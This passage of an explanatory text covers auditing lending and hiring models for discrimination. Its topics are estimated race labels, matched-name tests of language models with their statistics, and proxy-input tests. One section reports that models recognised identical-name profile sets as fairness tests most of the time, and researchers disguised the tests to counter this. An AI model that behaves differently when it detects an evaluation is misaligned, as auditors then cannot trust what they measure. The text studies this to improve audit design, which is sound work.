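An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. One is to assign each person to the likeliest group, sometimes leaving out anyone whose highest probability falls below a threshold. The other is to split each person between groups, so that someone with a 0.8 chance of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a White one. The weighted approval rate for group r is then

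Σ pᵢᵣ yᵢ / Σ pᵢᵣ

where pᵢᵣ is person i's probability of belonging to the group, and yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved the person and 0 if not.

Chen and colleagues use two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each to show what can go wrong. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The auditor knows these proportions and every decision, but not who belongs to which group. The first two rows of the table are their examples, and the other two use different approval rates. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours group A.

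| Approved in rich area (A, B) | Approved in poor area (A, B) | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighting | Range the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 only |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 | −14 to 94 |
| 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 | −6 to 86 |
| 80%, 60% | 80%, 60% | 20 | 8 | 3.2 | −52 to 60 |

Assigning everyone to their most likely group puts the whole rich area in group A and the whole poor area in group B, so it measures the gap between areas. That overstates the gap between groups when approval depends heavily on where people live, as in the first three rows. In the last row, the lender ignores the area and favours group A everywhere, so the mislabelled people make the two groups look more alike than they are.

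Weighting is exact when people with the same name and address have the same chance of approval whatever their group. It understates the gap if group A does better than group B among such people, and overstates it if group B does better. For two groups, the result that Chen and colleagues prove amounts to

weighted gap − true gap = −(1/P(A) + 1/P(B)) × average of p(1 − p)d

where P(A) and P(B) are the groups' shares of all applicants, p is a person's probability of belonging to group A, and d is group A's advantage among people with the same name and address. In the last row, p(1 − p) is 0.21 in both areas and d is 0.2, so weighting misses 4 × 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.168, or 16.8 of the 20 points. The true impact ratio there is 0.75, but weighting gives 0.96. A lender that disadvantages group B in every neighbourhood would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule.

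The same problems appear in real data. Chen and colleagues analysed about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which the applicant's race was known, and estimated race from the census tract alone. Assigning people to groups by threshold overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased both the overstatement and the share of applicants left out, which rose from 6.5% to 63%. The lower threshold did better only because two opposite errors partly cancelled, and an auditor can't count on that happening in other data.

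In North Carolina, both methods understated the gap between the shares of Black and White voters registered as Democrats. McCartan and colleagues reported an actual gap of 54.6 percentage points, but assigning voters to their most likely group gave 32.5 and weighting gave 24.1. Race is unusually closely tied to party, even among neighbours, so the errors in a lending audit may be smaller. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that assigning people to groups always exaggerates a gap.

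Weighting can be accurate for an audit of a model, because the model gives the same decision to people with identical inputs. If the group probabilities take every input into account, d is therefore zero. Ordinary BISG ignores income, debts and most other inputs to a credit model. Including them would take a separate dataset with both the inputs and people's true race. For the related task of using estimated labels to test whether inputs are proxies, Sharma advises lowering the threshold for marking an input as a proxy.

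### Correcting the estimate or reporting a range

McCartan and colleagues propose a method called BIRDiE that compares surnames within the same area. Suppose people with one surname are 80% likely to be Black and 54% of them get loans, while people with another are 20% likely to be Black and 66% of them get loans. Everyone else in both groups is White. If surname itself makes no difference to approval once race and area are fixed, then

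0.8b + 0.2w = 0.54
0.2b + 0.8w = 0.66

where b and w are the Black and White approval rates. The solution is b = 50% and w = 70%, a gap of 20 points. With equal numbers of people under each surname, weighting would have given 56.4% and 63.6%, a gap of only 7.2 points. BIRDiE does this with many surnames at once and keeps the estimated rates between 0 and 100%. In North Carolina, its best version estimated the party gap at 48.5 points, far closer to the true 54.6 than either standard method.

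The assumption about surnames is plausible for a credit model that doesn't use them as an input. It fails if a résumé screener's output depends on applicants' names. It can also fail if applicants from different countries share a racial category but have different approval rates. The auditor can test for this by adding the surname's likely origin to the model.

Some researchers avoid such assumptions and calculate the full range of gaps consistent with the data. In the third row of the table, the lender approved 77 people in the rich area and 23 in the poor one. The rich area has only 70 people in group A, so at least 7 of the approvals there went to group B. Group A could have received as many as 93 of the 100 approvals, with 7 going to group B, a gap of 86 points. It could also have received as few as 47, with 53 going to group B, a gap of −6 points, so either group could have had the higher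 approval rate.

More informative names and addresses narrow the range. If each area were 95% one group, with the same approval rates, the true gap would be 55 points and the possible range would be 49 to 69 points. That range is useful because even its lower end is a large gap.

### Getting better labels

The simplest alternative is to ask people. A voluntary survey gives the auditor self-reported labels, but it can be slow and produce few replies. If a tenth of applicants are Black and a fifth of people reply, 1,000 invitations produce about 20 Black respondents, too few to detect a 15-point gap reliably. Whether people reply can also depend on the decision they received. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, and 40% of approved applicants reply but only 20% of rejected ones. Among respondents, the approval rates are 75% and 62%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75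 to 0.83. The lender knows every applicant's decision, so it can correct for this by giving rejected respondents twice the weight of approved ones. It cannot fully correct the result if reply rates also vary by group, for example if rejected Black applicants are the least likely to reply.

Even a modest survey can help check estimated labels. Among respondents with a BISG probability of about 0.8 of being Black, about 80% should say they are. The auditor can also compare approval rates across self-reported groups among respondents with similar probabilities, which shows whether weighting is likely to understate the gap.

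Auditors can also link applicants to records that list their group, such as the voter files of states that ask for race. Linking covers more people than a typical survey but misses anyone who isn't in the records, and false matches add errors. McCartan and colleagues lost 22.1% of North Carolina's voter records because race was missing or they could not match the record to a commercial file that located addresses. Linking also requires a legal basis for combining the data.

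A trusted third party can hold the group labels, match them to the lender's decisions and return only totals. The lender never sees an individual's race, which may make applicants more willing to give it. Someone still has to collect the labels, and the parties have to pay for secure systems and agree on who may use the data. A total for two or three people can reveal how the lender treated each of them, so small groups need protection. In the EU, the ban on access by other parties could rule out this arrangement for data processed under Article 4a.

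### Reporting the uncertainty

An audit report based on estimated labels should state how many labels came from applicants themselves, which data and what size of area the estimates used, and how many people the auditor could not match. It should also give the gap under each method and the assumption behind that method. In the two-surname example, the auditor could report a gap of 7 points from weighting and 20 points from the surname comparison, and state that the lower figure is right only if race makes no difference among people with the same name and address.

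Auditors should include a warning with any confidence interval, because McCartan and colleagues caution that in large samples even small violations of the assumptions can matter more than sampling error. A lender with a million applicants could report a weighted gap of 3 points, plus or minus 0.2, when the true gap is 20. The auditor should report the sampling error separately from the range of results under different assumptions. If that range runs from a trivial gap to a serious one, the audit has not ruled out a serious gap, and the obvious next step is to collect some self-reported labels.

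## Testing the model with matched applications

A gap in selection rates can reflect real differences between the groups' applicants. To rule this out, the auditor can run a matched-application test, submitting applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name, and comparing the decisions. If the model favours one set of names more often than chance would explain, the names are the cause. The auditor also does not have to estimate missing group labels, because the auditor assigned the names.

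### From employers to models

Social scientists developed this method, called a correspondence experiment, to test employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They sent most employers two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a distinctively Black name on one of each pair. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Employers favoured the White-named applicants for 111 adverts and the Black-named applicants for 46. For the other 1,166, they treated both groups alike, nearly always by calling nobody. The gap was 4.1 percentage points among the stronger résumés and 2.3 among the weaker ones, so an experiment with only weaker résumés would have found a smaller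 gap.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, aiming for four Black-White pairs per job. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of White-named applicants and 23.0% of Black-named ones. The gap varied widely between companies. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black-named applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating, expecting no more than 5% of those identifications to be wrong. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average, but only because some favoured men and others favoured women.

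Researchers can't send an employer the same résumé under two names without arousing suspicion, so they assign the names at random to different résumés and rely on a large sample to even out differences between the résumés. A language model normally keeps no memory of earlier requests, so an auditor can submit the same application under both names, thousands of times if necessary.

### Designing the test

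The auditor starts with base applications that resemble the real ones and cover a range of quality. Borderline applications are the most informative, because an application that the model would accept or reject under any name cannot reveal a gap. In *Can AI Judge You?*, for example, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. One model's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted every version. A yes-or-no test on that résumé would have had little chance of detecting the effect of a name.

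Next, the auditor chooses the signals. A good signal is easy to recognise and conveys little besides group membership. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names from birth records and asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each one. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive them as Black names, even though they were common among Black babies. Names can also suggest social class, so using many for each group is safer. Kline and colleagues had about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, and found no clear evidence that employers treated first names within a group differently.

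The auditor should also check that the model recognizes the group each application is meant to signal. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked four models to identify the intended group from résumés that contained names, affiliations and sometimes a language. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for White versions, for which they mostly answered that they could not tell. A comparison with "White" applicants may therefore be a comparison with applicants whose background is not obvious to the model.

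Every base application should appear under every name, so that differences between applications aren't mistaken for bias. In a side test of reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*) accidentally assigned weaker applications to the Black names. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for the applications assigned to White names. The raw results for one of the new wordings seemed to show a 0.32-point penalty for Black names, but the penalty fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

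The auditor then fixes the prompt and settings, which should match the employer's or lender's own system, including the job description, the form of the answer and the number of applicants the model considers at once. Realistic context can matter a great deal. In an experiment cited by Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 percentage points once the prompts included it. Auditors usually set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. The output can still vary, so it is worth submitting some applications twice under the same name to see how often the decision changes anyway.

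### Counting discordant pairs

A discordant pair is a matched pair of applications that received different decisions. If both applications succeed or both fail, the pair contains no evidence that the model favours one name over the other. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant succeeded, and c is the number in which only the Black-named applicant did. If names make no difference on average, each of these pairs is like a coin toss, and χ² exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

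In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this test on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real US job postings for entry-level roles and created four pairs of applicants for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Their names came from the lists used in the two field experiments. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and say only "yes" or "no" to giving the applicant a phone interview.

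The oldest model, GPT-3.5, said yes to only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and to only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap in callback rates is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs, (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. McNemar's test gives

χ² = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

In 1,396 fair coin tosses, we would expect about 698 heads, give or take 19, so getting 953 by luck is practically impossible. The two-proportion z-test would also have shown a significant gap, with a z of about 8, but the paired test is equivalent to a z of 13.6. The paired test is more sensitive because it ignores the variation between job postings, which affects both applicants in a pair equally.

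The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 and five later models. A positive gap favours White names.

| Model | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap (points) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 0.5 |
| Grok-4.1-fast (2025) | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | 5.3 |
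| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 47 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 104 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues also applied the Bonferroni correction to limit false positives. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each model needed a χ² of about 8.5. The gaps for Grok-4.1-fast and Gemini-2.5-flash were no longer significant after the correction, which left seven later models with a significant gap in favour of Black names. Pairs that share a job posting are not fully independent, but the conclusions held when the researchers allowed for this.

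A similar test for sex covered 13 of the models, with 48,048 pairs each. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, although one of those gaps was not significant after correction, and the remaining two showed no significant gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.80 points. It approved about a quarter of applications, so the gap implies callback rates of roughly 22% for men and 28% for women. The impact ratio is about 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule.

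The number of discordant pairs is worth reporting even when there is no overall gap. Changing the name changed GPT-oss-120b's decision in 2,803 pairs (11.7%), about equally often in each direction. Some of these decisions may have varied even if the name had stayed the same. If the names did cause the changes, the model treats many individuals arbitrarily without favouring either race overall. Roy and colleagues similarly found no significant overall effect when they tested Indian surnames associated with different castes, but one model scored the same surgeon's résumé 30 with one surname and 70 with another. They picked out such cases after seeing the results, so the cases do not show how common large differences are.

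Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models, probably due to changes in the training that companies use to shape a model's behaviour. Their data fit this explanation but do not test it, and they include only one model from the older generation. They also compare GPT-3.5's gap with one of 1.6 percentage points in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, whose main estimate is 2.1. The resemblance is loose with either figure, because GPT-3.5 approved 91% of applications and the employers contacted only 24%. A gap of two points therefore means about 2% fewer approvals for Black-named applicants from the model, but about 8% fewer callbacks from the employers.

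In the study, GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of applications in the race test and 45% in the sex test, even though the prompt was the same. Most of the other models' approval rates barely changed between the two tests. The paper does not explain the 32-point difference, which is many times larger than any gap between groups.

### Does the format of the question matter?

Other audits disagree about which groups language models favour. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits, of which two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite and two had mixed results. Several of them tested GPT-3.5 and got different results. Lukk argues that the format of the question could explain the disagreement. In Lukk's tests, 14 models gave minority claimants slightly higher ratings when they rated requests for charitable aid one at a time, but put some minority groups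 lower when they ranked the requests side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, consumer lending and emergency medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. For each field, they took 12 invented profiles from AgentFairBench and paired each with 40 names, ten for each of four racial groups. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked sets of four, with ties allowed.

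The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's. None of the 36 gaps was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In the two that would have been significant without the correction, the models rated Black-named applicants higher than White-named ones, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 points in lending. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, well within the range expected by chance.

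The reversal did not appear either. In hiring, the difference between the rating and ranking results for Black names was 0.01 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of the scores. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, so this result alone could not rule out a reversal as large as the one in the charity study.

### Detection floors and planted disparities

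An audit can fail to find a gap because the model has none or because the audit was too weak to detect it. The detection floor is the smallest gap that the audit would probably have found. Vohra and Ravikiran define it as the gap that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. For yes-or-no decisions on matched pairs, this is roughly

floor ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)

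where n is the number of pairs and d is the share of them that are discordant.

For example, 5.8% of GPT-3.5's pairs were discordant. If an auditor had tested it on 500 pairs, the floor would have been about 3 percentage points, and the audit would have missed the real gap of 2.12 points about half the time. The floor drops to that gap at about 1,000 pairs, and it was about 0.4 points with the full 24,024. A finding of "no significant difference" reported without a floor could come from a test of any of these sizes.

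If a test can reliably detect small gaps, an auditor can use it to rule out gaps large enough to matter. The auditor chooses the smallest gap that would matter before the test, then checks whether the data rule out a gap that large. Vohra and Ravikiran set their limits at the largest relevant gaps from the charity study, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. Their rating data ruled out gaps of that size in all three fields. Their first set of hiring rankings was too small, so they collected more, and the combined data ruled out any penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 places. They disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps the test could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so it could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the charity study.

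Those limits made sense for testing the charity study's claim, but an employer or lender needs limits based on what a gap would mean for applicants. A difference of 0.09 rating points may be harmless if a recruiter reads every application but serious if thousands of applicants are tied at the cut-off.

Planted disparities check whether the analysis works in practice. The auditor inserts a gap of known size and sees whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four gaps in the triage rankings:

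| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted gaps, but the intervals for the two smallest gaps include zero. The analysis could therefore reliably detect a gap of 0.25 but not one of 0.10, and the gaps in dispute are smaller than 0.10.

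Planting a gap in the results tests only the statistical analysis, which would recover the gap just as well if the model had never noticed the names. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they did not measure whether their models noticed them. An auditor can check this by asking the model to guess each applicant's group in a separate request. The auditor can also remove a real qualification from some applications, as Roy and colleagues did. If that hardly changes the model's decisions, finding that names don't change them either is only weak evidence that the model treats groups equally.

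### List position and recognisable tests

The position of an application in a list mattered about as much as any demographic signal. In the rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran, being listed first improved an applicant's place by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049, though the difference could be due to chance. Roy and colleagues found a much stronger effect in the other direction, with four different models favouring later résumés. Two of these models chose the weaker résumé in a pair more often than the stronger one when the weaker one came second. An auditor who always lists one group first could mistake a position effect for bias, so each group needs to appear in each position equally often. The position effect also matters to employers who use a model to compare applicants, because it can keep a good applicant from any group from getting the job.

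Models can also recognise some tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four copies of one profile under names from four racial groups, the models gave all four the same rank every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied every set of profiles that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and called those sets fairness tests just as often. The ties may therefore be the sensible answer to identical applications rather than a sign of a hidden preference, but this format cannot measure bias in either case.

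The researchers avoided the problem by rotating the names among profiles of different quality, so that each racial group had strong and weak profiles equally often. The models then described only 2% of these disguised sets as fairness tests. They never did so when they saw one application at a time, which is reassuring for studies like the one by Gao and colleagues. When the question was multiple-choice, the models chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised sets, but they also chose it for 74% of sets with no demographic contrast, so offering the option evidently prompted the answer.

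In the charity study, Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. The racial gap was $36 when the requests were identical except for the names, and $121 when the requests also differed in other ways, which disguised the test. An auditor testing a model that compares applicants should therefore use varied applications, even though they make the analysis more complicated.

### Weighing the evidence

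Gao and colleagues found significant gaps in most of their models, while Vohra and Ravikiran found none. The studies share one model, Qwen3.5-397B, and their estimates for it are close. Gao and colleagues found that it approved Black-named applicants 1.04 percentage points more often, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran found that it rated them 0.03 standard deviations higher, with an interval from about zero to 0.06. Only the first result is significant, mainly because it rests on 24,024 pairs, compared with 120 ratings for each group in the second study.

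The yes-or-no results are harder to reconcile. Vohra and Ravikiran report a detection floor of about 0.5 percentage points for hiring decisions, which should have been low enough to detect a one-point gap. But each group had only 600 decisions across the five models, so the observed gap of 0.2 points amounts to a single decision. The names seem to have changed hardly any outcomes, probably because most of the 12 profiles were clear acceptances or clear rejections for each model. In the study by Gao and colleagues, which covered thousands of jobs, changing the name changed the decision in 2% to 15% of pairs. The 0.5-point floor therefore applies to those 12 profiles and is weak evidence about borderline applicants. Gao and colleagues' larger study is better evidence on whether names affect callbacks, while Vohra and Ravikiran's is better evidence about formats because it used several on the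 same applications.

Other recent audits suggest that the type of decision matters too. Keita and colleagues created 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave men's versions higher average estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whereas women had the advantage in callbacks. But the men's versions also contained words such as "decisive" where the women's had words such as "empathetic", so the researchers tested the wording and the gender markers separately in four models. With the descriptive words held fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, and in only one when it described a senior expert with fairness training. GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women by 1.85 points in callbacks, showed no significant effect of the name and pronouns on salary. A model could still favour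 women when choosing whom to interview and men when suggesting pay, so an auditor should test every output that the employer uses.

Explicit labels can produce larger effects than names. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) gave six small models each candidate's race or sex as an explicit label and varied the wording of the job advert. Adverts that stressed "cultural fit" and polish sharply lowered the scores of candidates who were not White, and further tests pointed to the label as the main cause. The models scored how well a job suited a candidate, so a low score may partly reflect a prediction that the candidate would feel unwelcome. Such scores could still harm applicants if a job site used them to decide which adverts to show each person.

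These audits indicate that names alone usually have small effects on recent models' decisions, most often favouring Black applicants and women when the decision is whether to interview. They do not show that language models in general discriminate against either group by name, or that they are free of bias. Results vary with the model, the task and the prompt, so published audits of other systems are a poor substitute for testing the one in use.

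### What a name swap cannot detect

A name swap holds every other input fixed, so the auditor can attribute a difference to the name but cannot detect discrimination through the other inputs. The model in the loan clerk example takes neither name nor race as an input, so a name swap would produce no discordant pairs, even though the model charges White applicants less on average. The same test would have found nothing wrong with Earnest's use of the average default rate at an applicant's college.

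In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) changed the neighbourhood instead of the name. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations and made a second version of each that placed the home in a mostly White area of the same city with a similar income level. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. They then asked four small language models to approve or deny each version. Three models denied the minority-area versions significantly more often in most comparisons, while the fourth showed almost no gap. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, denying 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0% of the same applications when the home was placed in a mostly White area.

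Llama-3.1-8B is also the model that favoured Black names most strongly in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues. The two results measure different things because the tasks and groups differ, but they show that a name test in one setting is a poor guide to how a model responds to other signals elsewhere. The mortgage prompt also stated the minority share of the area's population, which makes the gap larger than one might expect if the prompt had given only an address.

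Results are harder to interpret when the auditor swaps inputs other than names. Changing an applicant's college or work history may change their qualifications as well as what the application suggests about their group, so a different decision is not necessarily discrimination. The auditor also has to know which inputs to change, which is difficult when a model combines dozens that each reveal only a little about the applicant's group.

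## Checking the inputs for proxies

An auditor who suspects discrimination through inputs other than names has to examine those inputs directly. For each input, the auditor needs separate evidence on whether it reveals the applicant's group, whether the model uses that information, and whether the input predicts the outcome for reasons other than group membership. An input that reveals the group may have no weight in the model, or may predict the outcome for unrelated reasons.

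### How lenders screen their inputs

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about fairness testing in US finance for *The Fair Lending Model*. Most firms start by checking the list of inputs for protected attributes and asking whether each remaining input has an intuitive link to creditworthiness. They then calculate which inputs are highly correlated with a protected attribute. Many firms keep colour-coded lists, in which green inputs have a clear and defensible link to credit, yellow ones need more analysis and red ones are banned.

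The interviewees had no agreed cut-off for "highly correlated", and one lawyer complained that regulators had given no concrete guidance. But a better cut-off would not fix the problem, because correlation is a poor measure of what an input can reveal about a protected characteristic.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans and 10,000 of them belong to a minority group. One input records whether the applicant has an account at a small community credit union. Only 100 applicants do, and all of them belong to the group. The correlation between the account and group membership is

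(0.001 − 0.001 × 0.1) / √(0.001 × 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

The numerator is the share of applicants who have the account and belong to the group, minus the share we would expect if the two were unrelated. A perfect correlation is 1, and this one is only 0.09 because the input does almost nothing to identify the group's other 9,900 members. But it identifies all 100 account holders as members, and a tree ensemble can lower all their scores with a single yes-or-no split. Selection rates would barely show the harm either, since rejecting all 100 would lower the group's approval rate by at most one percentage point.

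### Sharma's test for single inputs

In November 2026, Sharma proposed a test that looks for an input's most revealing value instead of averaging over all its values. Upstart, the online lending marketplace where Sharma works, funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

The test measures an input's proxy capacity, the extent to which someone could work out the protected attribute from that input. For an input with categories, the auditor calculates the group's share of the applicants with each value and takes the largest share. For a number such as income, the auditor can sort applicants into ten equal-sized bands and do the same for each band. The input counts as a proxy if the largest share reaches the threshold

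T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence, meaning how many times more common the value is inside the group than outside it.

The formula is Bayes' rule in terms of odds. If a group makes up 3% of applicants, the odds that a random applicant belongs to it are 3 to 97. Among applicants with a value that is 19 times as common inside the group as outside it, the odds are 57 to 97, so about 37% of them belong to the group. With B = 19, T is therefore about 0.37 for this group, and it is 0.95 for a group that makes up half the applicants. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would make proxies for small groups much harder to find. A value would have to be 614 times as common inside the 3% group to reach it, but only 4.75 times as common inside a group that makes up 80% of applicants. In the credit union example, T is 0.68 and the share is 100%,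 so the test flags the input.

The law doesn't set a value for B. Sharma suggests calculating it for inputs that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, and using those figures as a guide. A firm can also set two levels of B to sort its inputs into low, medium and high risk. The firm also has to choose how wide to make the bands. Wide bands can hide a small cluster of group members, while very narrow ones will sometimes contain only group members by chance. Sharma recommends calculating a confidence interval for the share to avoid false alarms, and the version of the test used on real data compares the interval's lower end with T.

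Sharma first tried the test on artificial inputs. The data had 10,000 records, 20% of them from the group, which gives a threshold of 0.826. The table shows the average results for three inputs that strongly reveal the group. The last column is the share of random pairs, one from inside the group and one from outside, that the input ranks correctly.

| How the input reveals the group | Largest share found | Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
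|---|---|---|---|
| The group's share rises steadily with the input | 0.89 | 0.62 | 94% |
| The group is concentrated in one middle band | 0.86 | 0.02 | 52% |
| A rare value, held by 1% of people, marks the group | 0.85 | 0.18 | 51% |

All three inputs exceed the threshold, but only the first can be found by correlation. The correlation in the second row is close to zero because group members' values are, on average, no higher or lower than other people's. The test was less dependable in borderline cases. For inputs built to sit exactly at the threshold, its average estimates were between 0.74 and 0.81, so it would often have missed them.

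Sharma then ran the test on the Adult dataset, a public collection of US census records, again with B = 19. It found some obvious proxies, such as "husband" for men and "wife" for women, and a less obvious one, work in private households, where 94% of the 242 workers were women. The test did not flag "married", but would have with B = 3. In the main married category, 89% of the people were men, compared with 67% of the whole dataset.

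The dataset also illustrates a weakness of mutual information, another common screen, which measures how much knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about another. By this measure, being born in the United States was more informative about whether someone was Asian or Pacific Islander than being born in China, India or Vietnam. Only 1% of the US-born people were in that group, compared with 98% of those born in Vietnam. US birth scored higher because it applied to nearly 44,000 people and made each of them slightly less likely to be in the group.

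The same strength of evidence can still leave different degrees of certainty about a person's group. The test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for "other race", even though only 20% of the people born there were in that category, because the category made up 0.8% of the data. The test can also miss values that exclude a group. Suppose 10% of applicants are Black, but only 1% of those who attended certain colleges are. The threshold for non-Black applicants is 0.994, so the test would not flag those colleges, where the non-Black share is 99%, even though an employer who favoured them would shut out most Black applicants.

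Estimated group labels also blur the differences between values. If the estimates average 0.9 for members and 0.1 for everyone else, and 95% of the people with a given value are members, the estimated share will be 86%. Sharma gives a formula for lowering the threshold to match, but it does not work for zip codes when the labels come from BISG, because BISG already uses the address to estimate race.

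### Does the input predict the outcome for other reasons?

Sharma's test does not use the outcome. Under a definition from Federal Reserve economists, which Sharma cites, an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its link with the group. Credit history length, for example, is not a proxy for age under this definition if longer histories still go with fewer defaults among people of the same age. Sharma objects that whether an input counts as a proxy then depends on what the model predicts, and that the definition does not measure how strongly the input predicts group membership. Both objections are fair, but an auditor still needs to know why an input is useful, because the lender will have to justify using it.

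An auditor can check whether an input is a proxy by fitting a model of the outcome twice, first without the protected attribute and then with it, and seeing whether the input's weight changes. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), Colorado's insurance regulator proposed this test in a 2023 draft regulation. The draft treated any change in an input's weight as evidence that the input might contribute to unfair discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission had used the same logic in 2007 to study whether credit-based insurance scores stood in for race and neighbourhood income. The test relies on what statisticians call omitted-variable bias, which occurs when a model leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and correlated inputs absorb its effect.

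In the loan clerk example, the model without race gave the zip code a weight of −0.6. If the developer adds race, that weight falls to 0, while the weight on salary stays at −1. The zip code therefore helped to predict the clerk's rates only because it stood in for race, while salary predicted them independently of race. Most real inputs fall in between. If a weight shrinks from 0.6 to 0.5, most of the input's usefulness is unrelated to the group, but the Colorado draft would still count the drop as a warning sign.

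The test has two other weaknesses. A tree ensemble has no single weight for each input, so the auditor has to compare how well the model predicts within each group with and without the input. The outcome may also be biased. If a manager gives poor reviews to everyone who took a career break, breaks will predict bad reviews among both men and women. Breaks would then pass the test, even though penalizing them may mostly hurt women.

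### Inputs that reveal the group only together

Sharma's test checks one input at a time, so several inputs can each pass it but together reveal the group. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants, and five values are each twice as common inside the group as outside it. Among applicants with a given one of these values, 18% belong to the group, well below the threshold of 68%. If the values are otherwise unrelated, having all five is 2⁵ = 32 times as common inside the group as outside it. The odds that an applicant with all five belongs to the group are then 32:9, up from 1:9 for applicants overall. That is a probability of 78%, which is above the threshold.

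To look for such combinations, the auditor can train a second model to predict the group from the first model's inputs, and test it on applicants who were not in its training data. The second model should be at least as flexible as the audited model, or it may miss combinations that the audited model can use.

*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) tested for proxies using the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Its models predicted each customer's gender from credit limits, bills and payments. Half of the tests also included personal details such as age and marital status, which improved the predictions. Given a random man and a random woman, the best model could tell which was which 65% of the time. Age was the most useful personal detail for predicting gender. Among the financial inputs, the credit limit and the latest bill were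 especially useful, and both also mattered in the models that predicted default.

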